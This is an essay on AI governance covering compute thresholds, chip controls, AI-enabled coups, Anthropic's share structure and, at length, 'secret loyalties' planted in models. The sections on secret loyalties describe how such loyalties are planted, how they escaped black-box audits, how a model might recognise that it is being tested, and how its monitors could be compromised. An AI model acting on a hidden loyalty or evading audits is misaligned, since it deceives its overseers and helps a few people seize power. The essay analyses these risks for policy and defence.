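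More efficient training makes compute thresholds less reliable. A developer can train a large model in private and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold, or improve an existing model with less than 1% of the computation used to train it. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach the same ability each year. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but also more harmless academic and business work. Defenders of thresholds usually reply that the most capable models still take enormous amounts of computing power, so regulators can use a threshold to choose which developers to examine first and base further decisions on tests of what a model can do. That is reasonable for finding the leading developers, but it gives little protection against dangerous smaller models.

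Efficient training could also make large clusters unnecessary. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they could, inspectors would have to look for many small sites instead of a few enormous ones.

All these mechanisms also depend on only a few companies making the best chips. If China produced enough competitive chips of its own, American rules about Nvidia's products would matter much less there. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Strict controls may give Chinese companies more reason to develop alternatives. Supporters of the controls reply that catching up could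 take years or decades, since the most advanced chips require equipment China cannot yet make.

Ansari's pessimistic guess is that this leverage will weaken by about 2032, and his optimistic guess is 2036. Even if companies had started work on on-chip meters in April, the meters would arrive between late 2031 and 2034, so they could easily come too late. Location checks avoid that wait where existing chips can run the software, so governments have a reason to start with them, even though the checks don't show what a chip computes.

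## Whether questions of power need technical input

Whoever issued expiring licences for AI chips could decide which countries' data centres kept running. Whether anyone should have that power is a political question, and many people would leave it entirely to politicians, lawyers and voters. The argument for involving engineers as well has three steps:

1. Who holds power over AI depends partly on facts about the systems, such as whom a model obeys when its instructions conflict, whether someone has hidden instructions in it, and whether outsiders can check.
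2. Institutions cannot police what they cannot check.
3. So the people who design checks on power need technical knowledge.

Questions of power need technical input, but it doesn't follow that technology can answer them. That is a much stronger claim, and the two are easy to confuse. A court that tries an embezzler needs an accountant to trace the money, but the accountant doesn't decide whether embezzlement should be a crime. Similarly, an engineer may discover that a military model would obey the president over the courts, but cannot settle whether it should.

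The second step is too strong, because institutions can sometimes do without a check. A parliament that cannot tell whether robot soldiers are loyal can refuse to buy any. It can also protect whistleblowers, who may reveal what no test would find. But refusing is risky if rival armies buy the robots, and even under a ban on autonomous weapons, someone must determine whether a weapon is autonomous. Legislators don't need to become engineers to deal with such questions, since they can get the knowledge they need from a panel, as the judge in the Yahoo case did.

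### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The report starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems that outperformed human experts replaced enough of them, someone could seize power with much less support. The report describes three ways AI would make this more likely.

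An organisation's AI systems could be openly loyal to its leader. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots would then obey illegal orders in some situations. This could happen without anyone plotting it, because the head of state has authority over the army and it is hard to specify when a robot should refuse his orders.

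AI systems could also have secret loyalties, working for one person while appearing to serve the public. Forethought thinks executives at AI companies are most likely to arrange this, since they have great control over how their companies build models. A company far ahead of its rivals might also be the only organisation able to inspect its models properly.

A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. An executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring on the grounds that it saves time, and a head of state could demand one for national security.

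Forethought recommends both institutional and technical remedies:

| Risk | Institutional remedies | Technical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Rules that AI must follow the law and not serve a party; no one person commands enough military AI for a coup | Tests by several independent teams of how models behave in unusual situations; logs of how people use them |
| Secret loyalties | Military systems from several independent developers; separate teams for each stage of development | Audits of the model, its training data and the code; a digital fingerprint of the weights that would reveal tampering |
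| Exclusive access | Sharing capabilities with auditors, legislators and staff; no single national AI project unless other risks require one | Security that also binds executives, such as requiring several people's approval to use a model without safeguards |

The institutional remedies depend on technical facts. Buying from several suppliers protects an army only if the suppliers did not all design their systems with the same company's AI. If they did, that company could have compromised every system, and an official who did not know how the suppliers worked might believe the army was much better protected than it was.

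The technical remedies depend on institutions in turn, because a leader can order staff to switch a safeguard off. Forethought replies that some protections are hard for one person to remove. For example, a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Forethought adds that many people who might seize power if they had an easy opportunity would not work to create one. The point about contracts may be optimistic, because a government can put more pressure on a supplier than other customers can. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over military-use agreements earlier in 2026, as Moran (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

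Sharing capabilities can conflict with other safety measures. Giving a hacking model only to vetted users keeps it from criminals but leaves fewer people able to resist anyone who misuses it. Forethought proposes giving such a model first to those who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring its use, and then sharing it more widely. Forethought would usually share strategic skill widely but limit military research to a few people supervised by several government bodies. Engineers can estimate how much harm each capability could do, but weighing the risk of terrorism against the risk of tyranny is a political judgement.

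Forethought calls the danger "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. Its evidence is mostly invented scenarios and historical parallels, such as the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Forethought also assumes AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Some of the conditions are now closer to being met. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. But these systems mostly assist soldiers and officials rather than replace them, so people can still refuse an order.

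### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues say that a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. They call that actor the "principal". It could be a government, a company or a single executive.

A secret loyalty must be both intended and hidden. A model that favours a politician because its training data happened to flatter him is biased, but nobody intended it. A company that openly instructs its model to promote the company's products has given it a loyalty, but customers and regulators can see it and object. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but it shows what one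 might look like in a product that people use.

Secret loyalties vary in when they take effect and in what the model then does. A model with the narrowest kind might respond to one particular signal with one fixed action. A model with the broadest kind might look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to help its principal. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties for study, but it is not yet known whether current methods could produce the broadest kind. A narrow loyalty is hard to find because the model behaves normally almost all the time. Auditors would have more chances to notice a broad one, although a model with good judgement might also recognise when it is being tested.

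Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives the best support for the argument's second step. It says that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to escape such oversight and therefore "necessitate technical solutions". This is largely right, since voters cannot object to a loyalty nobody knows about. But institutions can make secret loyalties harder to plant or less useful even if they cannot detect them. The paper's own recommendations include buying from several suppliers and restricting executives' access to the training process.

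### How inspectors would look for one

An inspector could start by listing the principals a model might plausibly be made to secretly serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that this list is short enough to work through, which makes secret loyalties easier to defend against than goals a model has acquired by accident. For each name, the inspector would write pairs of requests that differ only in whom they concern. One request might ask the model to investigate possible corruption by an executive on the list, and the other the same about a comparable executive elsewhere.

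If the inspector uses 100 pairs and the model is unbiased, the model should treat the executive under test better in about 50 of them. It would do so in 65 or more by chance only about once in 570 tests. An inspector who checked 1,000 names should therefore expect about two false alarms, and could test any flagged names again with new questions.

A high score on both tests would not prove a secret loyalty, because the model might have learned its preference from flattering news coverage. The inspector would still have to look for the cause. Both tests would probably miss a loyalty that depended on a particular signal, since the inspector would not know the signal.

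In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties in open-weight models to see whether auditors could find them. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only query the models failed to tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

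Inspectors with more access could search the training data, but that is not enough by itself. Kwon and colleagues warn that data can look harmless to a reader and still change a model's behaviour.

An inspector could also examine the model's internals to see whether one person has special weight in its decisions. This is a specific thing to look for, but every model contains more information about famous people than about others, and that information may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. Comparing the person with equally famous people could help. Narrow loyalties may leave fewer traces in the model.

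If all these checks fail, a second system monitoring the model during use could still limit it to small and subtle actions. Anyone able to tamper with the model might also tamper with its monitor, so Kwon and colleagues want governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source. A model from a rival company could help, because it is unlikely to share the secret loyalty. But if one company were far ahead, as Forethought fears, its rivals' models might not be good enough.

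The team proposes five lines of research:

- build test models with known loyalties
- measure how well existing tools find them
- study which kinds of attack are practical
- find out whether safety monitors can be compromised
- learn to detect and remove a loyalty without knowing what sets it off

Some of this work could help attackers. One team member, speaking personally, suggested that researchers could publish what they learn from test models without explaining how they made the models. That would reduce the danger but make the results harder for others to check.

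### Value choices that look technical

Critics of technical governance object that it disguises decisions about values as engineering. For example, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. If a model has been built to follow the law, whoever wrote its instructions will have decided whose reading it follows. If an auditor then tested the model and certified it as loyal, that choice would look like a measurement. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues themselves warn against relying on technical fixes alone for such problems.

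Debate about the accuracy of facial recognition can crowd out the question of whether the police should use it. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that almost all of them had very different error rates for different groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Some scholars responded by calling for more inclusive training data. Others answered that a system that recognised everyone equally well would put more people at risk. Better data could reduce the error rates, but it would not settle whether the police should use the system.

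The objection is a good reason to separate measurements from value choices, for instance by publishing a model's instructions along with its test results. It is a weaker reason to leave engineers out, because they can also expose a choice that others have avoided. Politicians can agree that military AI should obey "lawful orders" without saying who decides what is lawful. An engineer training the system needs an answer, and can show politicians what the system would do without one.

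### The politics of bridges and tomatoes

A related objection is that the tools themselves favour some people over others. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a dispute about power, as a law can. His most famous example was about 200 low bridges over the parkways on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, had them built too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach.

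The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual". Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and with a planner who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event. The parkways' rules also banned buses, so low bridges would have made little difference while the ban lasted. But according to *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017), the historian Thomas Campanella later analysed data from the period and concluded that Caro was probably right. Moses's prejudice is much better documented than his instructions about the bridges.

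Winner's argument would hold without the bridges, because he also described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who thought the researchers had intended this; they had worked on a problem that mattered to large farms.

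Researchers who build oversight tools could make the same mistake. If an audit tool works only on the developer's computers and with the developer's consent, it leaves the developer in charge of its own inspection, whatever the tool's designers intended. Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, because investment and habit soon fix the design. These points undermine any claim that technical input is neutral, but they also strengthen the case for early input, since people who want to spread power widely have to understand a design while they can still change it. They also need a part in the design process, which farmworkers did not have when the university designed the harvester.

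### Why scientists cannot police themselves

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser examine the role of experts. They conclude from the history of nuclear physics, genetic engineering and lie detectors that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some journals held papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed the gap in publications and took it as confirmation that fission could make a weapon. After the war, the US government built a much larger system of secrecy. Officials then used it against scientists who had campaigned for civilian control of nuclear technology. The scientists' lawyers often could not see the information relevant to their cases.

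Scientists and local residents both shaped the early rules for combining DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the guidelines came out, however, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, and scientists explained their plans to people without scientific training. In February 1977 the city adopted its own rules, which followed residents' calls for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

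This history counts against letting AI researchers decide how to oversee AI, but it partly supports the more modest claim that oversight needs their knowledge. The Cambridge board could write stricter rules because scientists had explained what they planned to do. Scientists also helped keep lie detectors out of American courts by showing how little evidence there was for them. They had less success outside the courts. In 1983 a congressional research office estimated that American employers outside the federal government gave more than a million lie-detector tests a year.

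### Experts who work for the companies

Many of the people who know most about inspecting models work for the companies that build them. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he holds about 239.5 million shares after the company's stock market debut, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they still have a large interest in the company's success.

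Employees may be honest and still choose research questions that suit their employer. They may also be unable to publish what they find. This is a serious problem if executives are the people most likely to want an AI that is secretly loyal to them, because the experts on detecting such loyalties would then work for the people they most need to watch.

Outside auditors, government laboratories and published tools can reduce this dependence. Forethought wants detection research shared with auditors so that auditors know as much as the companies do. Rival companies also have a reason to expose each other's models. But outsiders need the companies' permission to examine closed models, and companies can usually pay experts more than governments can. These measures therefore only partly answer the objection, and a complete answer would require public money and legal rights of access more than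 better inspection methods.

### When oversight becomes surveillance

Tools built to watch the powerful can also help the powerful watch everyone else. Winner described this danger in connection with plutonium. If power stations used it widely as fuel, terrorists could try to steal it. Governments would have a good reason to stop them, which could justify background checks, wiretaps, informers and perhaps even martial law, and these safeguards could produce a police state even if nobody wanted one.

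Some remedies for AI-enabled coups carry a similar risk. Forethought recommends that companies log what people ask models to do, review patterns of use and have models alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. A system that might expose a general's plot in a democracy could also report people organising a strike under an authoritarian government. As with the Clipper chip, users would have to trust whoever had access.

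The best reply is that some tools reveal much less about the public than others. Comparing how a model treats two executives does not require reading private conversations, because the inspector writes the questions. Checking training data or weights does not reveal what users asked either. Legislators could favor these methods and limit close monitoring to dangerous settings, such as military use and the development of new models. Several bodies could share control of the logs so that no official could search them alone.

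These limits would help only where courts and legislatures could enforce them. A government that ignored its own laws could extend the monitoring to everyone, and engineers who had made monitoring cheap would have helped it do so. Researchers therefore have a reason to work first on methods that do not need users' data, even if logs would sometimes reveal more.

### A perfect tool with one owner

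A thought experiment separates how good a tool is from who controls it. Suppose one government has a device that reveals every loyalty in any model without error, and no one else can build or borrow one.

The government could protect its army from foreign sabotage and warn its citizens about products that secretly served a company. It could also plant loyalties in its own models and announce that they had passed inspection. If it found that a rival's model secretly served someone, it could keep quiet and use the knowledge for blackmail. Citizens and other countries would have to trust what it said about any model. A perfect device could therefore concentrate power further.

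Now suppose that the courts, the opposition and several foreign governments have the device too. It works exactly as before, but the government can no longer lie about its models without being caught. But if the device were useless, sharing it would achieve nothing, because an opposition party on an oversight committee cannot expose a model's loyalty if nobody can detect it.

A good tool and a fair distribution of access both matter, and neither can replace the other. Distribution is partly a technical matter. No device can determine whether a government ought to share the device's results, but sharing them would be much safer if others could verify them without seeing the model. Whether they can depends on the kind of cryptography that auditors are now testing.

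### Anthropic's controlling share

Some questions about power over AI have little to do with how the systems work. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two single shares that matter far more:

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls | When it ends |
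|---|---|---|---|
| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | No end date |

Neither share carries a right to profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock. The founders could give away 98% of their other shares and keep the same control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F vote follows the split among public shareholders. The founders control most shareholder votes but do not choose most of the board, because the trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

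KSL reports in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share structure, which gives them 50.1% of the vote, protects them from investors who might want faster profits at the expense of safety, but it would protect them just as well if they made bad decisions. Investors who dislike the structure can refuse to buy the shares, and legislators or stock exchanges could restrict shares with extra votes. These are matters of company law and finance. The founders would keep their majority even if an inspector proved that no Anthropic model had a secret loyalty.

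Technical knowledge matters more when the question is what the people in control can do with the models. If changing a model required approval from several independent people, a founder could not secretly make it loyal to himself. The directors elected by the trust would need someone who could check that this safeguard worked. But the company's leaders could abolish the requirement unless a law or contract prevented them.

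Legal control also has limits. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the company depended on Microsoft, its other investors and its own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. They pressed for his return, and he was back in five days, as Time recounts in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.
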